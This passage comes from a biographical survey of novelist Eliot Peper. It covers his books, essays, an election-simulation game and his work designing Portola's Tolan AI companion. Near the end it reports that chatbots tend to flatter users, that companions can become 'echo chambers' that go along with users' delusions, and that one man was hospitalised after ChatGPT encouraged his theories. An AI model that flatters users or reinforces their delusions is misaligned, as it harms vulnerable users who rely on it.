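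Taiwan is a second bottleneck, because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips there. Phones, cars and weapons all depend on chips, so a state that can cut off the supply, or the machines that make them, has power over its rivals. From 2019, for example, the Dutch government gave in to American pressure and withheld the licence that ASML needed to ship its most advanced machines to China. A small state can also use this dependence for protection. Peper told Lux Capital that Taiwan built up its chip industry so that the rest of the world could not easily let China have the island. He probably oversimplifies the policy, since Taiwan's planners also wanted exports and growth.

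In *Veil*, solar geoengineering is dangerous because so many people could afford to try it, whereas chips confer power because hardly anyone can make the best ones. That scarcity suits a spy story, in which a few people with the right access can matter a great deal. Past Forward dates *Foundry* to 11 October 2023 and gives its jacket text, which reveals little except that two spies are locked in a room with a gun and playing for power. Peper said the chip supply chain attracted "real-world espionage", with China and the United States competing over it. The podcast's host compared the novel to Michael Crichton's *Airframe*, which he remembered as a thriller about China trying to steal an aircraft maker's secrets.

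Peper contrasted his plots with Michael Crichton's. In the usual technology thriller, he said, somebody invents something, it goes wrong, and the heroes restore the world as it was. His own characters also deal with the damage, but then they keep living with the invention and try to use it "with more intention". *Veil* and the Analog trilogy fit that description well. *Reap3r* fits less well if, as Critiquing Chemist's questions imply, the people who built the murder app are still at large when the book ends.

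Most of the public discussion of *Foundry* has come from people who already liked Peper's work. The host of the 2023 podcast had been reading him for about ten years, and Samuel Arbesman, who hosted *The Orthogonal Bet*, later endorsed Peper's next book.

### Ensorcelled: ninety pages in the mountains

*Ensorcelled*, published on 8 October 2025, follows Tam, a twelve-year-old who wants to stay at home and play a new video game, *Ark of the Shadow Moon*. His parents make him go camping in the Sierra Nevada, where he gets to know a girl called Lenny, goes on a night adventure with her and sees a mysterious light. The book has no conspiracy and no company trying to run the world, and the catalogue Fantastic Fiction lists it as fantasy. Tam narrates, and his mind keeps wandering to what might happen and to games he has played. The host of Miles & Mountains thought Tam might have imagined the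 whole adventure. Peper said that he had meant it to be real, and was delighted by the confusion.

The research was mostly personal. When his son was born, Peper noticed how odd he must look, staring at a "weird rectangle", to a baby who found even a slipper on the floor fascinating. The story is set at a lake that he and his friends visit with their children every summer and whose location they keep secret. He had imagined the camping trip as the opening of a much longer novel, but while writing he found that it already contained everything he cared about, so he stopped at ninety pages.

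He has always preferred short novels, and he told Lux Capital that he learns from stand-up comedians and Taylor Swift songs how much a story can leave out. But Isabelle and Jamedi both wanted *Reap3r* to be longer, and Peper says his wife, who reads every first draft, has asked for more on all of his books. Brevity probably suits *Ensorcelled* better because it has one narrator and a handful of characters, whereas *Reap3r* had five main characters to bring together.

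Peper said that more strangers had written to tell him they cried over *Ensorcelled* than over any of his other books. Feld (2025), a friend of Peper's, called it "genius" in *I'm Ensorcelled by Books by Friends*. The bookseller Allstora prints endorsements from Arbesman and the writers Craig Mod and Kevin Kelly. On Goodreads, 68 percent of the book's ratings are five stars, against 37 percent for *Reap3r*, but one reader explained that he had given five "to support further Eliot's work". Lucas Carlson was glad that Peper took the appeal of games seriously and did not preach. Jonathan Crabb liked the message but found the prose "a little overblown", and another reader thought the ending used an unnecessary cliché.

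In the summer of 2026, two friends who had read the book organised a treasure hunt at the lake for thirty adults and a dozen children, with wax-sealed scrolls and a flotilla. In *Make art that makes people make art*, Peper (2026) describes being thrilled that the place had inspired a book, which in turn inspired a game.

Peper had earlier advised that the feed controls only people who let it. That advice should fit Tam better than it fit Dag, because nobody is deceiving Tam. He can stop playing the game whenever he likes, but it still takes his parents to get him into the car.

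## Essays, newsletter and work on AI characters, to 2026

Peper also writes about technology outside his novels. By 2020, his biography on Techdirt, a technology policy website, listed Harvard Business Review, TechCrunch, the Verge and VICE among the outlets that had published his work. According to the University of Colorado Boulder, a stage version of his short story "Victory Condition" sold out its run.

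### Essays on technology and power

On 9 November 2018, ten days after *Borderless* came out, Techdirt published Peper's interview with the fantasy novelist Robert Jackson Bennett. In Bennett's *Foundryside*, written instructions make objects defy the laws of nature, and four merchant houses dominate society. Peper compared the houses to technology monopolies and asked how people could use such powerful technology without creating an oligarchy. Bennett blamed technologists for selling a product and leaving the market to find its uses, which makes its morality someone else's problem. "Markets make good servants but poor masters," he said. He expected change only from a threatened group with enough power to fight back, a less optimistic view than Peper's in *Breach*, which hopes for reform by a company's leaders.

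In *How Reading Books Instead Of News Made Me A Better Citizen*, published on Techdirt on 6 February, Peper (2020) returned to the reading experiment behind *Bandwidth*. He argued that stories have political consequences because they become part of their readers. As examples, he said that the Allies were inspired by stories of resisting oppression and the Nazis by stories of racial superiority. He also credited his new reading habits with making him more active. He had helped design a political game and co-created an online art project that raised money for ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom. But this is one man's experience, and the essay goes on to recommend his trilogy. Someone who gives up the news also loses one way to learn what governments and companies are doing.

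A third essay, *The Possibility Engine*, is about how stories influence the people who build things. "We can only build what we can imagine," Peper writes. Among many examples, he says that the film *WarGames* prompted Congress to pass the first anti-hacking law and that *Contagion* led the British health secretary to order extra Covid vaccines. The essay is undated, but the biography beneath it lists *Reap3r* and not *Foundry*, which suggests he wrote it in 2022 or 2023.

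Peper counts only stories that had an effect. *Accidental Prophets and Texas Sharpshooters* is much more sceptical. The essay appeared on the website of Hieroglyph, an Arizona State University project that published science fiction meant to inspire real inventions. It praises the project's stories but says they are not changing the world. The best-known idea in the collection was a steel tower twenty kilometres high, and nobody but its inventor, Neal Stephenson, was seriously talking about building one. The title refers to a marksman who shoots at a barn and then paints the target around the holes. Peper's list has the same weakness, although some of the influences on it may well be real.

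### The newsletter and a surfing app

Peper writes a Substack newsletter, which The Bookshop Podcast described as monthly. A typical issue opens with a short essay, followed by a book recommendation, a few observations or quotations, and some links. Peper usually closes by asking readers to tell their friends when they fall in love with a story.

In the 2026 issue about the treasure hunt, Peper also recommends Larry McMurtry's *Lonesome Dove*, complains that Google Docs has no dark mode in the browser, and describes a chocolate factory where twelve production staff can make 10,000 bars a day. He also answers a question he often gets about how to write science fiction in the age of AI. He says that "nothing's changed" and that he stays curious about technology, spends time with people already living with the newest of it, and writes a novel when he cannot get a what-if question out of his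 head.

Peper had changed how he solved other problems, though. In *Solving weirdly specific problems*, another 2026 issue, he describes making Dialed, a surf forecasting app for the San Francisco Bay Area. He considers the forecasts of Surfline, the dominant company, unreliable for San Francisco's beaches. With "approximately zero programming experience", he used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software from plain-language instructions. He identified the best public data sources, defined what he wanted and drew up a detailed plan, and Claude built a working app in one go. After he refined it, friends asked to use it, so he put it in the App Store with a modest subscription to cover maintenance.

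Peper argues that Surfline would never bother with something so local, and that without AI, Dialed would have cost more to build than its few customers could repay. Dialed is simpler than the word "forecasting" implies, since it only collects public data and helps surfers decide for themselves. Still, a novelist made and sold software that he could not have written himself. He bypassed Surfline, the dominant company, by relying on two larger ones, using Anthropic's AI to write the code and Apple's store to sell the product.

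### Machine Learning President

According to Seattle Review of Books, Peper was editing Scout.ai, a magazine about science and fiction, in 2018. The magazine's founders, Berit Anderson and Brett Horvath, conceived *Machine Learning President*, a live game for about 40 people that simulates the 2020 presidential election. Techdirt's *We Brought Our Election Simulation Game To Chicago* names Peper and Randy Lubin, who runs a game studio, among the designers.

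Some players represent candidates and others represent interest groups, among them Wall Street, Russia and the Republican donor Robert Mercer. The groups offer candidates cash, technology or influence over blocs of voters in exchange for public endorsements of their policies. Players can also buy technology to spread their messages. Lubin based the scoring on real models of voters. The player representing Kamala Harris won the first full game, held in San Francisco in February 2018.

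The designers wanted to help pro-democracy groups prepare for the kind of manipulation that Cambridge Analytica had practised. A month later, Mercer's daughter Rebekah, whose family had backed Cambridge Analytica, played several rounds with friends on a ski holiday. According to Gizmodo's *‘Machine Learning President’ Designers Have No Idea*, the designers learned of this from The New Yorker and did not know how she had got the rules. Her lawyer said the game did not reflect the family's views, and she probably lacked the details needed to run it properly. Still, the designers cannot control who uses the game to learn how money and technology can bend an election.

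The radio host Peter Sagal, who played in Chicago that autumn, noticed that nobody used the candidates' speeches to persuade anyone. The factions had already made their deals in 15-minute rounds, and the speeches only confirmed them. In *Bandwidth*, power comes from changing what people think. Sagal took the game as a lesson about real politics, but players were always likely to make deals because the rules reward them.

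### Stories that companies keep to themselves

Large companies also pay Peper for science fiction that the public never sees. He described this work in TechStuff's *How Science Fiction Changes the Real World*, a podcast interview recorded in 2025 and released on 14 January 2026. In his account, senior managers of a Fortune 500 company want to know what to focus on for the next ten years, so they hire management consultants, who gather data and extend the trends. Data can only cover what has already happened, he said, so the consultants predict a future much like the recent past. He agreed that this approach is usually right and should make up most of the analysis, but said that a few companies then hire a novelist to imagine something much stranger.

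The client usually sends a structured brief on a theme such as how AI will affect its business. Peper said he has always turned down the brief and suggested something else. He thinks he is probably much worse than the consultants at predicting the future, and that his stories are useful because they keep managers from settling on a single view of it. He also thinks a story, unlike a slide deck, lets people feel what it would be like if a product worked or failed. His example of fiction influencing a product is Amazon's Kindle, which was code-named Fiona after a girl with an electronic book in Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*.

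The vividness that Peper values can backfire. Grounded Curiosity's *Getting the Future Wrong* takes up the journalist Rose Eveleth's argument that chief executives can become so enamoured of one well-written future that they plan for it as though it were a fact. The writer recommends collecting as many different futures as possible. A single commissioned story could leave managers as fixed on one future as before, though a more exciting one. Confidentiality agreements prevent Peper from discussing individual projects, so outsiders cannot tell whether any story improved a decision.

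Other writers share Peper's doubts about prediction. Boing Boing's *How science fiction affects (but does not predict) the future* (2019) calls the genre's predictive power "vastly overstated", and Finn (2025), in *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind*, describes the genre's role as exploratory. Yet Peper benefits from a reputation for foresight. Techdirt's *Sci-Fi & Scenario Planning* (2018) introduced his fiction as close to "eerily-accurate prognostication". When the TechStuff host asked whether Peper's stories had consequences, Peper listed subjects from his novels that had since become real. He said he had written about a pandemic a year before Covid, though for *Reap3r* the gap was a few months at most. He warned against reading science fiction for its predictions only after giving this list.

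### How Portola makes an alien

Peper's largest project for a company is Tolan, an AI companion made by Portola, where he is head of story. Tolan uses a large language model to talk with each user as a lasting character. The character is a cartoon alien, also called a Tolan, that lives on its own small planet on the user's phone.

In *Designing Tolan, Part 1*, Mehta (2025) traces the product to late 2023, when he and his cofounders realised they would soon be able to build a convincing voice conversation with an AI model. They designed the alien before they knew where it came from. A mutual friend told Peper that the company wanted a science fiction writer. Peper at first wondered whether the world really needed such a product, but Quinten Farmer, the chief executive, changed his mind by showing him how the system worked.

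Peper began by writing short stories, on the theory that a culture consists of the stories its members tell about themselves. He wrote new ones when a question arose from some part of the app, rather than planning the whole world in advance. Peper (2025) explains this approach in *AI Isn’t Only a Tool*, an essay published by the technology newsletter Every on 28 April 2025. A film's backstory has to cover only what the camera shows, but a user can ask a Tolan about anything, even the tournament bracket for an obscure alien sport, and the model will invent an answer.

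One such question was how an alien could know so much about Earth. The models behind Tolan had learned from the internet, so a Tolan could talk about almost any human subject. Peper wrote a story in which the aliens discover Earth by picking up signals on the Relay, a faster-than-light communication device, and never travel there. The first thing they find is the human internet, which curious Tolans read obsessively.

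The team then adds the important facts from each story to a memory that all Tolans share. A Tolan can therefore explain how it knows about surfing in a way that fits the Relay, even if nobody wrote that answer in advance. Each user's conversations go on to change that user's Tolan and its world, so two Tolans' worlds may differ slightly. The Relay makes an awkward feature of the model part of the character by giving the alien a reason to know things, but it does not make what the alien says more accurate.

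Peper soon moved from stories to prompts. He told TechStuff that George Lucas could write C-3PO's lines, whereas Peper has to get a model to come up with lines in character. At first the team wrote detailed prompts that structured the conversations, but the results were stiff. In *This AI Alien Will Bring In $4 Million This Year in Revenue*, an AI & I interview with him and Farmer released on 17 April 2025, Peper said the model needs a hook instead of an outline and has to learn to be "the best improv actor possible". He took the approach from *Impro*, by the theatre teacher Keith Johnstone, who recommends inventing freely and later bringing earlier ideas back in new combinations. The team gives a Tolan small set-ups that it calls "situations", such as an embarrassing moment. The Tolan reacts to and remembers them, and they gradually become part of its personality.

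The app also tailors each Tolan to its user. A character called the Oracle interviews each new user. One set of prompts then turns the transcript into a summary of what that person seems to care about, and another invents a Tolan to complement them. A commenter on Peper's essay liked the Oracle's questions but disliked having to name a Tolan before meeting it.

Peper can change how the character behaves without waiting for a programmer. In *How Portola empowers subject matter experts to improve AI quality*, Altunyan describes how a science fiction writer, a behavioural researcher and a game designer find problems in conversations and put revised prompts straight into the live product. The article is a customer story for Braintrust, which sells tools for testing AI products.

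### Users, revenue and interested parties

Portola's growth figures come from the company and its staff. In *Introducing Tolan*, Farmer (2025) wrote on 25 February that more than 500,000 people had made an alien friend and that the company had raised $10 million. By the April interview, annualised revenue had risen from $1 million to $4 million in four weeks. That figure projects current subscription income over a full year, so Portola had not yet earned $4 million. Peper reported more than 800,000 downloads in his essay and over a million in *Ghostman*, the newsletter issue announcing it. Downloads include people who tried the app once. A later podcast, Sources' *This AI will push back if you're rude to it*, gives annual revenue of over $20 million and a price of $25 a month.

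Portola employs Peper, so he has a financial interest in people accepting AI companions. Every is not neutral here either, because Dan Shipper, who runs it and conducted the April interview, is on Farmer's list of Portola's investors.

### Peper's views on AI

Peper compares today's AI to the early years of cinema, when people used static cameras to film stage plays. Editing and close-ups came later and made film an art of its own. He sees most current uses of AI as cheaper versions of old ones, but expects it to produce new kinds of storytelling in the same way. According to Shimabukuro (2026), a computer generated about 95 percent of the text of *Death of an Author*, a 2023 novella by Stephen Marche. The book fits Peper's description of the early stage because it uses a new technology to produce an existing form.

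Tolan is a less certain example of the new art. Its users ask what to make for dinner, and Farmer promotes it as a way for people to feel less overwhelmed by their lives. If users mainly want support, a good story is not enough, because bad advice from a companion can harm them in ways that bad advice from a fictional character cannot.

Peper suggests that people may come to use computers by talking to a character, though he adds that he "could be totally wrong". Asking a friend what to cook feels different from asking a neutral tool, and he thinks users value that feeling. *AI friends too cheap to meter*, a critical essay about companions on jasmi.news, accepts that people choose these products because they like them. But it calls human-like AI "a devil's bargain", because companies gain loyal customers and also become responsible for relationships they do not know how to manage. When one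 company changed its model, some users grieved as if a friend had died. The essay also predicts that AI will influence people more by being liked and trusted than by being right. That makes a friendly character a risky way to deliver information, even when the company means well.

Chatbots tend to agree with their users and praise them. Peper says Portola has to fight this with every new model, partly by learning how that model behaves. He also thinks a character with its own goals and fears flatters less, because the model has more than the user's wishes to work from. Farmer says Tolans stand up for themselves when users are rude.

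The idea is plausible, but objecting to an insult is easier than telling a friendly user that he is wrong. Peper describes a Tolan as "always on your side", and the jasmi.news writer gives that as a reason companions become "echo chambers of one". She also calls language models exceptional improv actors, and worries that they will go along with whatever part a user offers them, including a delusion. The skill at improvising that Peper tries to bring out in a Tolan is therefore also a source of the danger. He could fairly reply that her most serious case, a man who ended up in hospital after ChatGPT encouraged his theories, involved a general chatbot and not a character with a life of its own.

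Giving an AI companion a life of its own can also keep users coming back. Robison (2024) found in *Friend's AI chatbots have issues* that a rival company, Friend, greeted visitors to its site with a "digital soap opera" of AI companions in crisis. Portola's approach is gentler. Farmer says the company tunes what a Tolan reveals about itself to model healthy attachment, using a framework he calls SPT. This is probably social penetration theory, which holds that people become close by gradually revealing more about themselves. If so, the technique that makes the attachment seem healthy also strengthens it.

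The evidence on how many people use AI companions is better than the evidence on how companions affect them. The jasmi.news essay cites a 2025 Common Sense Media survey in which 52 percent of American teenagers were regular users of AI companions, not counting those who used AI only as a tool. Most still preferred their human friends. The survey measured use, so it cannot show how many had become dependent. Portola reports that 78 percent of users say Tolan improved a real relationship. That figure would be more persuasive if an independent study had compared these users with similar people who did not use Tolan. Portola also has a financial incentive to keep people using Tolan, since it loses $25 a month when a user no longer needs one.

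Peper uses AI models to brainstorm, which he says partly replaces the writers' room that television writers have and novelists lack. He also uploads each finished chapter to all the major models and asks for line edits with reasons, then makes by hand the changes he agrees with. He never asks for a rewritten chapter, because he does not want the models' "median judgment" in his prose. This method let him revise his latest manuscript several times in a day or two instead of a month or two. He found the tools "effectively not useful" for drafting a novel.

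Peper said this in 2025, about the models of the time, and stressed that it was only his experience. Others have gone further, and by July 2026 Bernoff (2026) was discussing an AI-assisted bestseller in *Writing as code; an AI-augmented bestseller; authors as narrators*. Peper's view is consistent with his job at Portola, because he cares about every word of a novel but has accepted that with Tolan the model will choose the words.

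Peper told the host of TechStuff that he was not very bothered by the idea of companies training models on his books. He said he gets far more value from the models than he pays for, even for help with tasks like fixing a sink. He also does not fear imitators, because more than a million new books already come out in the United States each year and the hard part is getting anyone to care about one.

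That answers a worry about competition, but it does not settle whether companies should ask authors for permission or pay them. A writer can object to unpaid use of a book even if the book never loses a sale. Peper also has an unusual reason to be relaxed, since he draws a salary from a company whose product depends on such models. Scarce attention does not protect authors from a flood of machine-written books either, and those books could make attention even scarcer. In *The End of an Era*, the novelist Hugh Howey feels "awful for anyone who wants to tell a story post-2026", because readers will always suspect them of using AI. Peper is much less exposed to that suspicion because he had published most of his novels before ChatGPT existed.

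In these essays, newsletters and interviews, Peper does not discuss catastrophic risk from AI or how governments should regulate AI. He comes closest in Every's *The surfboards, split keyboard, and improv guidebook fueling Eliot Peper’s AI worldbuilding*, where he recommends Robin Sloan's *Moonbound*, calling it the first science fiction he has read that "genuinely engages with the promise and dangers" of current AI, but does not say what he thinks the dangers are.
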